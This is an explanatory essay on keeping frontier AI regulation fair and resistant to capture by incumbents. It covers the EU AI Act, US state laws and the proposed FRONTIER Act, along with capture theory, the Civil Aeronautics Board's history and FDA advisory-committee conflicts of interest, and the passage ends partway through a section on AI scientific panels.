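# Fair rule-making for frontier AI: processes that keep regulation objective and open to competitors

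## Who writes AI rules and what makes a process fair

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require these companies to study and limit the most serious dangers of their models, such as help with making a biological weapon. These laws leave many questions open, including what counts as a proper risk assessment, which companies must do one, who checks it and what happens when a company does it badly. Public bodies settle many of these questions through rule-making, the process of turning a statute into specific binding requirements. Technical committees, testing laboratories and courts settle others later.

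Both industry and government can make AI rule-making unfair. A handful of companies hold most of the expertise on frontier models, most of the money and nearly all of the access, so officials have to learn the subject from the companies they mean to regulate. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture usually benefits incumbents, the firms already established in a market when officials write the rule. But officials and politicians can also distort rules to favour a friendly company or punish an awkward one. A safeguard against one of these problems may make the other worse. For example, a regulator well shielded from politicians has fewer allies when the industry puts pressure on it.

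### Who has made binding rules by December 2026

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the laws. A company whose general-purpose model carries what the Act calls "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission supervises the companies through its AI Office, and the Act set August 2026 as the date it could start fining them.

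In the United States, the states were the first to regulate frontier AI. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the largest frontier developers must publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and must tell state officials about critical safety incidents. A safety framework explains how a developer tests for dangers and what it does about them. Illinois's SB 315 will soon require developers to hire independent auditors as well, and California is about to start designating private organisations to verify AI risks under SB 813.

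Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal government has improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a power over foreign trade, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and OpenAI reportedly came under pressure from the White House to restrict its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules.

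The leading proposal to replace it with something firmer is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists them as Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Scott Franklin, Scott Peters, Erin Houchin and Suhas Subramanyam, and gives the bill's purpose as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. In exchange, it would preempt (override) similar state laws. No state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of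 the laws the sponsors have in mind. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state governments buy. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed, as of 9 September, no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day of its introduction. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

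Preemption has been the most disputed part of the bill from the start. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the wording could override all three state frontier laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt to date but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The sponsors accepted some of these criticisms, according to MLex reporter Emma Whitford's *AI transparency bill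 introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026). The July clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date, so the loss of state authority would be permanent. The bill also does not explain whether "new" obligations include those already in law. On 1 September Trahan was pressing the committee to take up the bill, calling current federal practice "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026).

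### One requirement, from statute to appeal

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is only a bill, but it lays out the whole process for requiring developers to assess catastrophic risk before they release a model.

Congress would define catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers would identify the level of model capability that could pose it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that identifies these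 capability thresholds, measure each model against them, and publish the results before or at the model's release.

An agency narrows that freedom. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have 180 days to issue rules on the minimum content of frameworks. Under the notice-and-comment procedure, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The proposal, comments and evidence go into a public file called the docket. At this stage the agency can make a loose phrase such as "identifying risk thresholds" more specific, for instance by listing dangers that every framework has to cover.

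Agency rules seldom specify the details of a test. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", but does not name the body that decides what is widely accepted. Much of that decision would probably fall to the people who write consensus standards, which are technical specifications agreed in a committee of interested parties under fixed procedural rules. EU law gives standards a formal role. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. For general-purpose models, companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Others would leave the details to a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government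 supervisor. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one for AI in the summer of 2026.

The developer runs the test itself or hires specialists. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, but a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass. The largest developers must therefore also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

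If a developer skips the assessment, the US Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive incident reports can sue too, but their case pauses while a federal case over the same violations is under way. The penalty applies to breaches of section 4 of the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says frameworks must conform to the agency's minimum requirements, but section 4 lists its own requirements and does not mention the agency's. A developer that met section 4's requirements but ignored the agency's could at least argue that it owed no penalty, and a judge would have to decide.

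Appeal rights are the least developed part of the process. A developer can defend itself in the penalty case and appeal the judgment, and general US administrative law would let it challenge the agency's rule in court. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds a special hearing and a special court route only for emergency orders. A developer that thinks its IVO got the science wrong cannot appeal the findings. It has 14 days to say in writing how it will act on the IVO's recommendations, and the same IVO then gives an opinion on that response. The Under Secretary may order another assessment to validate the findings, but the developer has no right to one.

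### Three meanings of "objective"

Nearly everyone in these debates wants regulation to be objective, and they can mean quite different things by it.

People who call for objective regulation sometimes mean that the criteria should be measurable. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and two engineers with the same logs should agree on whether a model exceeds that threshold. Sometimes they mean that the person deciding should have no stake in the outcome. The bill serves that aim by banning financial ties between a developer and its auditor, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. Sometimes they mean that the decision should follow the evidence, so that different test results would have led to a different decision.

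A rule can be measurable, impartial or based on evidence without having the other two qualities. Officials might set a computing threshold where an incumbent lobbied for it, which would make the rule measurable but neither impartial nor based on evidence. A developer's own safety team may follow the evidence scrupulously and still work for a company that loses money with each week of delay. A panel of scientists with no stake in the outcome may read the same results and disagree about whether a model gives a would-be poisoner meaningful help, because there is no agreed scale for measuring that help.

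The standard that IVOs would apply looks precise but leaves much to judgment. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. If that means comparing expected values, a model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event that finely. Evidence can rule out some answers, but within the range that remains, the verdict depends on who is judging and how they weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster. Impartial judges and published reasons therefore matter more than better metrics for this part of regulation.

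### Six yardsticks, and where they collide

People mostly want six things from a fair process: open access, independence, reasons on the record, equal treatment of like cases, a way to appeal and periodic revision. These are old demands of administrative law, and they apply to a standards committee or a licensed auditor as much as to a ministry.

Open access means that anyone a rule affects can see the proposal and comment in time to change it, including a start-up or a university laboratory with no lobbyist. Independence means that the people who decide gain nothing from the outcome, and it must cover political as well as commercial influence. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does more to secure independence from companies than from politicians. An IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to win a licence. But the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary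 who grants the licence, and the bill gives that official no fixed term or protection against dismissal.

The other safeguards depend on the government giving its reasons publicly, because a court or a competitor cannot test a decision without knowing its grounds. Equal treatment means that developers with similar models and similar risks face the same duties. The government's actions in June 2026 did not fit this standard well. Within that month, it used a formal trade power against Anthropic and reportedly put private pressure on OpenAI. The two companies' models may have differed in ways that justified the different treatment, but outsiders had little way to tell.

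An appeal lets someone other than the original decision-maker review a dispute. Periodic revision keeps rules current as the technology changes. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would review the framework rules every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, but could raise the thresholds and not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act to cover those models.

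No procedure can fully satisfy all six, because they conflict. Openness takes time, but the 180-day deadline covers three separate sets of rules from an office that does not yet exist. A hurried comment period favors companies that already have lawyers and engineers to respond. In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend a model without prior notice under a provisional order lasting up to 45 days.

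Secrecy is a serious objection to openness, since a detailed account of how a model fails a bioweapons test could help someone who wants the weapon. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact trade secrets, security details and anything that endangers the public, provided they describe and justify each redaction. Assessment reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If a redaction in such a report looks excessive, the Under Secretary and federal or participating state attorneys general can have it reviewed, but rival developers and academics cannot. Officials are therefore the only outside check on whether developers are using the trade secret exemption to hide embarrassing information.

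Independence is in tension with competence because the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. A strict conflict-of-interest rule therefore shrinks an already small pool of experts.

Applying the same rules to every developer can also burden them unequally, because part of the cost of compliance is fixed regardless of a firm's size. A report that costs $1 million to prepare takes 2% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million and 0.02% of the revenue of one with $5 billion. Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends its graduated duties by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". That seems right, but graduated duties require lines between tiers, and every firm near a line has a reason to lobby over where it falls. Frequent revision gives those firms more chances to lobby.

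## How regulation comes to favour established firms

Companies lobby openly over thresholds, but a rule can also come to favour established firms without much lobbying, and sometimes without anyone intending it. Economists and lawyers have described several ways this happens, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another. For example, publishing every meeting with a lobbyist does not make a rule cheaper for a small firm to follow.

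### Organised interests and their moral allies

*The theory of economic regulation*, published by the Chicago economist George Stigler in 1971, concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler saw regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry that wants the use of that power can offer politicians votes, campaign money and jobs in return. Most economists at the time still saw regulation as something governments did to correct market failures.

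One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argued that it did not ask for cash because the existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery that opened. Established firms therefore tend to prefer controls on entry and output to money, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

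Consumers tolerate such arrangements because each loses little. Five billion dollars was about $25 for each American, too little to justify spending a day learning how import quotas work. A refiner with millions at stake could employ a lawyer to work on the subject all year. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman, in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), adds that a small group of producers can also organise more easily than a large group of consumers.

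Stigler thought regulation could favour small firms over large ones, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Companies that did not yet exist had no influence at all, just as a start-up founded in 2028 could not have commented on an AI rule written in 2027.

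An industry rarely wins favourable rules by asking for them outright, and the economist Bruce Yandle described the allies it needs. Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when his *Bootleggers and Baptists* appeared in 1983, had noticed that businesses often want protection from regulation's demands less than they want the protection regulation gives them. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, the idea came from old laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because the laws limited competition. The Baptists supplied a respectable public reason, so politicians could please the bootleggers without mentioning them.

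In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". One weakness is that knowing who supports a law tells us little about whether it is good. A Sunday ban may reduce drinking whatever the bootleggers earn from it. The theory is more useful for identifying which details of a law to examine closely, namely those on which its supporters want different things. Safety campaigners and a leading AI developer might both support compulsory testing before a model's release. The campaigners want tests that find dangers, whoever designed them, while the developer gains if the law requires the tests it already runs.

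### Information and a shared outlook

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how industry's advantage in expertise grows under notice and comment. The law sets no limit on the length of the comments that an American agency must consider, and if the agency overlooks a serious objection, a court may later strike down the rule. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to submit too much, and the agency protects itself by answering all of it in detail. As the rule gets longer and more technical, following it costs more, and groups with small budgets drop out.

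Wagner calls the result information capture. It can happen even to officials who are determined to resist the industry, and even when the companies are not trying to overwhelm anyone, whereas older accounts of capture depend on officials who are weak, ambitious or tired.

Much of the contact between regulators and industry takes place before the public sees a draft. Officials who want a rule to survive in court seek early help from the people best able to attack it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. In Wagner's preliminary counts from that study, the agency recorded an average of 153 meetings, letters and calls with industry before each proposal came out, compared with nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups.

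These figures measure only contact, and a company can have frequent contact without influencing the rules. Wagner also expects the problem mainly in technical rules that newspapers ignore, and accepts that prominent rules can attract strong campaigning from several sides. Rules for frontier models would be highly technical but would also attract public attention, so it is unclear how badly the problem would affect them.

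Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, because they share its background, know its people or admire its success. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about this and other forms of influence. Status came up in seven of them. One interviewee thought politicians echo executives' views because they enjoy being close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and insist that only people who build the models understand the risks. Such influence is hard to police, since the officials are sincere and the engineers often do know more. Many interviewees doubted that any targeted remedy would work.

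### Fixed costs

Fixed compliance costs can favour large firms even if nobody has influenced the rule. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with $50 million and 0.1% for a firm with $10 billion.

Suppose also that both firms made a profit of 10% of revenue before the rule. The small firm's profit of $5 million becomes a loss of $5 million, and it must double its revenue to $100 million to break even. The large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $990 million. If the rule keeps out rivals that would have taken 1% of the large firm's sales, and with them $10 million of profit, the firm loses nothing overall. If those rivals would have taken more, the firm gains. A company can therefore complain honestly about what a rule costs and still profit from it.

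In practice, compliance costs are only partly fixed, and legislators can exempt small firms, as the size thresholds in frontier AI laws do. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that regulation could be much of a barrier to entry when training a model costs a billion dollars. A rule that costs $10 million to follow would add only 1%. This is a good argument about companies that want to compete at the frontier, but a weaker one about companies that train smaller models or build products on other firms' models, if the rules also apply to them.

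The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some measured evidence that regulation can favour established firms. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors had fallen by 15% for users in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded in the market as a whole, but they lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

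This fits the fixed-cost account only loosely. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and a website worried about its own liability may have trusted Google's lawyers more than a small vendor's, regardless of what either company had spent on compliance. The finding is also poor evidence of capture, because the large technology companies had mostly lobbied to weaken the GDPR. It does show that a law can concentrate a market, at least for a time, even if the firms that benefit didn't ask for it.

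In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, and that courts can handle most harms from AI with the ordinary law of injury, contract, property and crime. Dickinson draws on history and economic theory but does not measure how much AI laws have helped incumbents. If the GDPR is a guide, the effect could vary considerably between markets.

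### The Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938–1978

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the best-known American example of a regulator that protected incumbents, had nearly all the procedural safeguards that reformers ask for. Congress began regulating the economics of air travel in 1938, and the CAB soon took over, deciding which airlines could fly which routes and controlling what they charged. From 1958 a separate agency handled safety, so the CAB's control of entry then had only economic purposes.

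Airlines already flying in 1938 received a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" more or less automatically. Any other applicant had to show that it was fit to run an airline and that the public convenience and necessity required the service. The Board gave public notice of each application, and any interested party could object, including the airlines already on the route. A hearing examiner then took evidence, heard cross-examination and recommended a decision. The Board then issued its decision with written reasons, and the losing side could challenge that decision in court.

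No new trunk airline, meaning a major carrier between large cities, got through this process while the system was intact. Stigler pointed out in 1971 that the Board had not allowed one since 1938. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported that the Board had approved none of the 79 companies that applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974. The Board did license some smaller airlines for local routes, and then shielded them from newcomers too.

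The Board could also stop existing airlines from adding routes. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, recalls in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years the Board refused, as a matter of policy, to hear any application for a change in route authority.

It is possible to estimate what this cost passengers because the CAB had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and California was large enough to support busy routes of its own. California's utilities commission supervised fares on these routes, but the state did not control entry until 1965. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that the CAB had let its airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they would have charged without regulation.

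*Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, by the lawyer Michael Levine, compares the California fare of $22.50 between Los Angeles and San Francisco with the Civil Aeronautics Board's fare for the same flight. Because the flight was the same, California's good weather and unusually heavy traffic could not explain a difference between the fares. Levine concluded that regulation did not benefit the consumer.

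The airlines did not get rich. According to Kahn, the trunk carriers earned an average of only 3% on their shareholders' money in the first half of the 1970s. Because they could not compete on price, they competed on service and bought more aircraft than they could fill. FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that most of the benefit went to airline workers and aircraft manufacturers. The Board clearly protected established airlines from new ones, but that protection was worth less to them than the simplest version of Stigler's theory would predict.

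Decades of hearings and written records did not prevent this, partly because an applicant to the CAB had to prove in advance that the public needed another airline, whereas an ordinary business only has to find customers. The established carriers could explain in detail at the hearing how many passengers they stood to lose. The passengers who would have paid less had no lawyer there, and most of them had never heard of the case. Even an honest examiner could therefore read the record and recommend a refusal.

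The Board also controlled its own calendar. If it never scheduled a hearing, it produced no record and gave no reasons, so a court had very little to review. Since each case dealt with particular routes, no single refusal looked like a decision to close the industry to new firms.

The system ended through deregulation rather than better hearings. Kennedy's subcommittee publicised the fare comparisons, Kahn's Board began letting airlines compete, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, which he wrote while chairman, Kahn (1979) agreed with Stigler that regulated monopoly offers an irresistible chance to redistribute income through prices.

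Peltzman describes a similar case, in trucking and railways, in the essay that Lancieri and colleagues collected. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then Republican leader in the House, blocked a White House plan to deregulate both industries because truckers and their union were lobbying in most members' districts. Four years later, as President, Ford made the same reform a top priority. By then inflation was high, and the government was paying billions to cover the losses of a bankrupt railway. Peltzman concludes that politicians usually stick with an existing system until it becomes too expensive to defend.

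### How researchers have studied capture in AI

Frontier AI rules are too new to have a record, so nobody can yet study them as economists studied the CAB. Researchers have interviewed insiders and read the news instead.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means shaping which problems officials think about and which solutions they consider, for example by publishing a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the starting point for a law. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence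 over academic research in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Only one interviewee mentioned the excess paperwork that worries Wagner, so officials seem to have had more trouble with information that AI companies withheld.

Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy.

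The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list probably influenced what they raised. The interviews also took place before any frontier AI law applied. One of the sceptics argued that developers had no interest in regulatory barriers yet because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That argument may have been reasonable in early 2024, but it is much weaker now.

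In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about technology. They then marked every mechanism they found in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The team counted 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing law. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify such behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

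The list is useful to anyone who wants to know what to look for, but the counts are harder to interpret. Two people read each article independently. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same ones in 44 and none of the same ones in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have reached different answers.

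The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Some of the 27 mechanisms also stretch the usual meaning of "capture". For example, a company that ignores copyright law may be behaving badly, but it has not changed a regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show whether any of this conduct affected a rule, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

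### What would prove capture

The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think that people allege capture far too easily. Carpenter writes in the book that a researcher who alleges it needs an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. The researcher also needs evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this shift, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused it.

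Stigler's statistics do not meet this standard. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found stricter limits where railways carried goods over short distances. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short trips, so the railways appeared to have influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report Carpenter's alternative explanation. States with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so legislatures that cared only about safety could have set looser limits there.

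The CAB comes much closer to meeting the test. It is reasonable to define the public interest as cheaper flights at the same level of safety, and the California fares suggest how far policy had departed from that. The established airlines also argued against newcomers in the Board's own hearings. There is still some doubt about the cause, because Congress wrote control of entry into the law in 1938 partly out of fear that competition would ruin a young industry, and some members of the Board probably shared that fear. The GDPR figures fail the test on intent because they show who gained but not who arranged it.

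Carpenter's standard applies equally when companies prevent or weaken regulation, which he calls corrosive capture. This may be the more common kind of capture. Peltzman, who admired Stigler's theory, thought it did not explain well how regulation begins, because industries often fight new rules and only later adapt to them and shape them. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies trying to weaken the EU AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold.

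Challengers do this too. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the start-up Mistral from requirements in the same Act. Such an exemption could be capture or a sensible protection for a small competitor, depending on how dangerous the exempted models are, which is why Carpenter insists on stating the public interest first.

Accusations of regulatory capture have also become a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make them, citing as one example the evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave to a House of Lords committee in 2023. That year the firm also announced that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. An investor in AI start-ups has as much money at stake in defeating a rule as a large developer may have in passing one. This financial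 interest does not make the accusation false, and the same applies to the charge that the leading labs want a cartel, but the accuser's interests deserve as much scrutiny as those of the accused.

To test any of these charges, a researcher would want the successive drafts of a rule, a log of who met officials between drafts, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Historians of the CAB had decades of transcripts and could use California as a comparison. Informal negotiations, like those that ended the US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, leave much less evidence.

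## Expert panels and conflicts of interest

A regulator that lacks expertise can consult outside scientists instead of depending on the companies it regulates. The European Commission has good reason to do so, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the scientists may have ties to the same companies, and officials may appoint people who already agree with them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, has long dealt with the first problem and has recently faced some of the second.

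### How the FDA takes advice

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA's more than 30 advisory committees work. The FDA usually asks the public for nominations and appoints members for up to four years. It can also add temporary members for a single meeting. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can appoint people without going through nominations. Each of the two committees that review opioids has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each may also have a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

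Before a meeting, FDA panel members fill in a confidential form listing any investments, grants and contracts connected with its topic, including those of their spouse and dependent children. FDA staff check the form for financial conflicts and for relationships that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. A member who has either must sit out the meeting (recusal) or get permission to take part. For a financial conflict, the agency can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to matter or if it needs the member's expertise badly enough. It must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. The agency generally doesn't publish the permissions it gives when a member's impartiality is in doubt.

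GAO counted 496 invitations, 15 recusals, seven private permissions and one waiver across 17 opioid committee meetings between 2018 and 2025. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, which was less than 5% of the member's investments excluding property. The decision may have been sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the FDA treats similar cases alike. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published ten-step method for judging financial conflicts. A 2012 law requires such guidance, but the FDA had not replaced it by March 2026.

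The meeting is normally public. Company representatives, invited scientists and anyone else with relevant information can speak. Members then often vote on a specific question, such as whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

### Do financial ties change votes?

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a statistical model with several variables to compare committee members' votes with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011.

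Committee members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

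This does not prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies choose their own advisers and may choose doctors who already believe in the drug. An official putting a committee together should worry in either case, because the sponsor's advisers are likely to favor the sponsor from the start.

The reassuring result about members with many ties does not rule out bias. Their odds of favouring the sponsor were 16% higher than for members with no ties. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real bias too small for the study to detect. A significant effect in one group but not in another also does not establish that the two groups differ.

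These ties probably changed few committee decisions. On average, 13% of participants had an interest in a company whose product was under review, which is about two people on a committee of 15. If each of them was 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected change was about a fifth of a vote. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on other research that also found little practical effect on outcomes. But my estimate would be too low if a conflicted member persuaded colleagues during the discussion, and one person can decide a close vote.

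### Who decides what the committee hears, and who sits on it

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 advisory committee votes, or 88%, between 2010 and 2021. Earlier studies it cites put disagreement at 28% for new drugs in 1997–2006 and 22% for votes in 2008–2015.

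When the FDA departs from its committees' advice, it usually approves a drug they opposed. By November 2022 it had approved 97% of the new drugs that had won a committee vote and a third of those that had lost one. Half of the approvals after a lost vote came more than 700 days later. There may have been new evidence by then, but the agency seldom asked the committee to review it. Some departures were more direct, such as the FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after a nearly unanimous vote against it.

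The high rate of agreement does not show that committees are powerful. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may persuade the FDA, but they may also be good at predicting its decisions, or the FDA may choose members who will support the decision it wants. The agency also has some choice over whether to consult a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much the choice of panel members can matter. The FDA was considering easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included experts who promoted these products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). In July the panel narrowly recommended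 wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

Kennedy's department had earlier promised to reduce conflicts of interest, and in April 2025 the FDA's commissioner said the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed. Michael Abrams, a researcher at the campaign group Public Citizen, feared that the effort was a "veiled pretext" for replacing committees with people who shared Kennedy's views, according to Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*. The peptide panel shows that a government can campaign against industry influence and still end up with a panel that has an interest in the outcome, though it does not prove Abrams right.

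### What stricter rules did to vacancies

Congress tightened the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules in 2007 and capped the number of waivers. The agency granted fewer waivers, and its officials complained that they could not fill panel seats. Vacancies reached 24% in fiscal year 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and Congress removed the cap that year.

FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* shows that vacancies rose from 21% to 28% in a year, even with the cap gone. Of the 762 people the agency contacted for that year's meetings, 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts of interest and 264 did not serve for other reasons. These figures understate how many experts strict rules keep away, because they leave out those who never put their names forward because they expected to be excluded. Still, other reasons were much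 more common among the people contacted, so a regulator that relaxed its conflict rules might still struggle to fill its seats.

### Three scientific panels on AI

The EU AI Act's scientific panel is the only one of the three main international panels on AI with a formal role in enforcing a law. The European Commission had independent chairs lead the drafting of its code of practice, but it wanted a standing body to help with enforcement. It appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission says most of them work in universities. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

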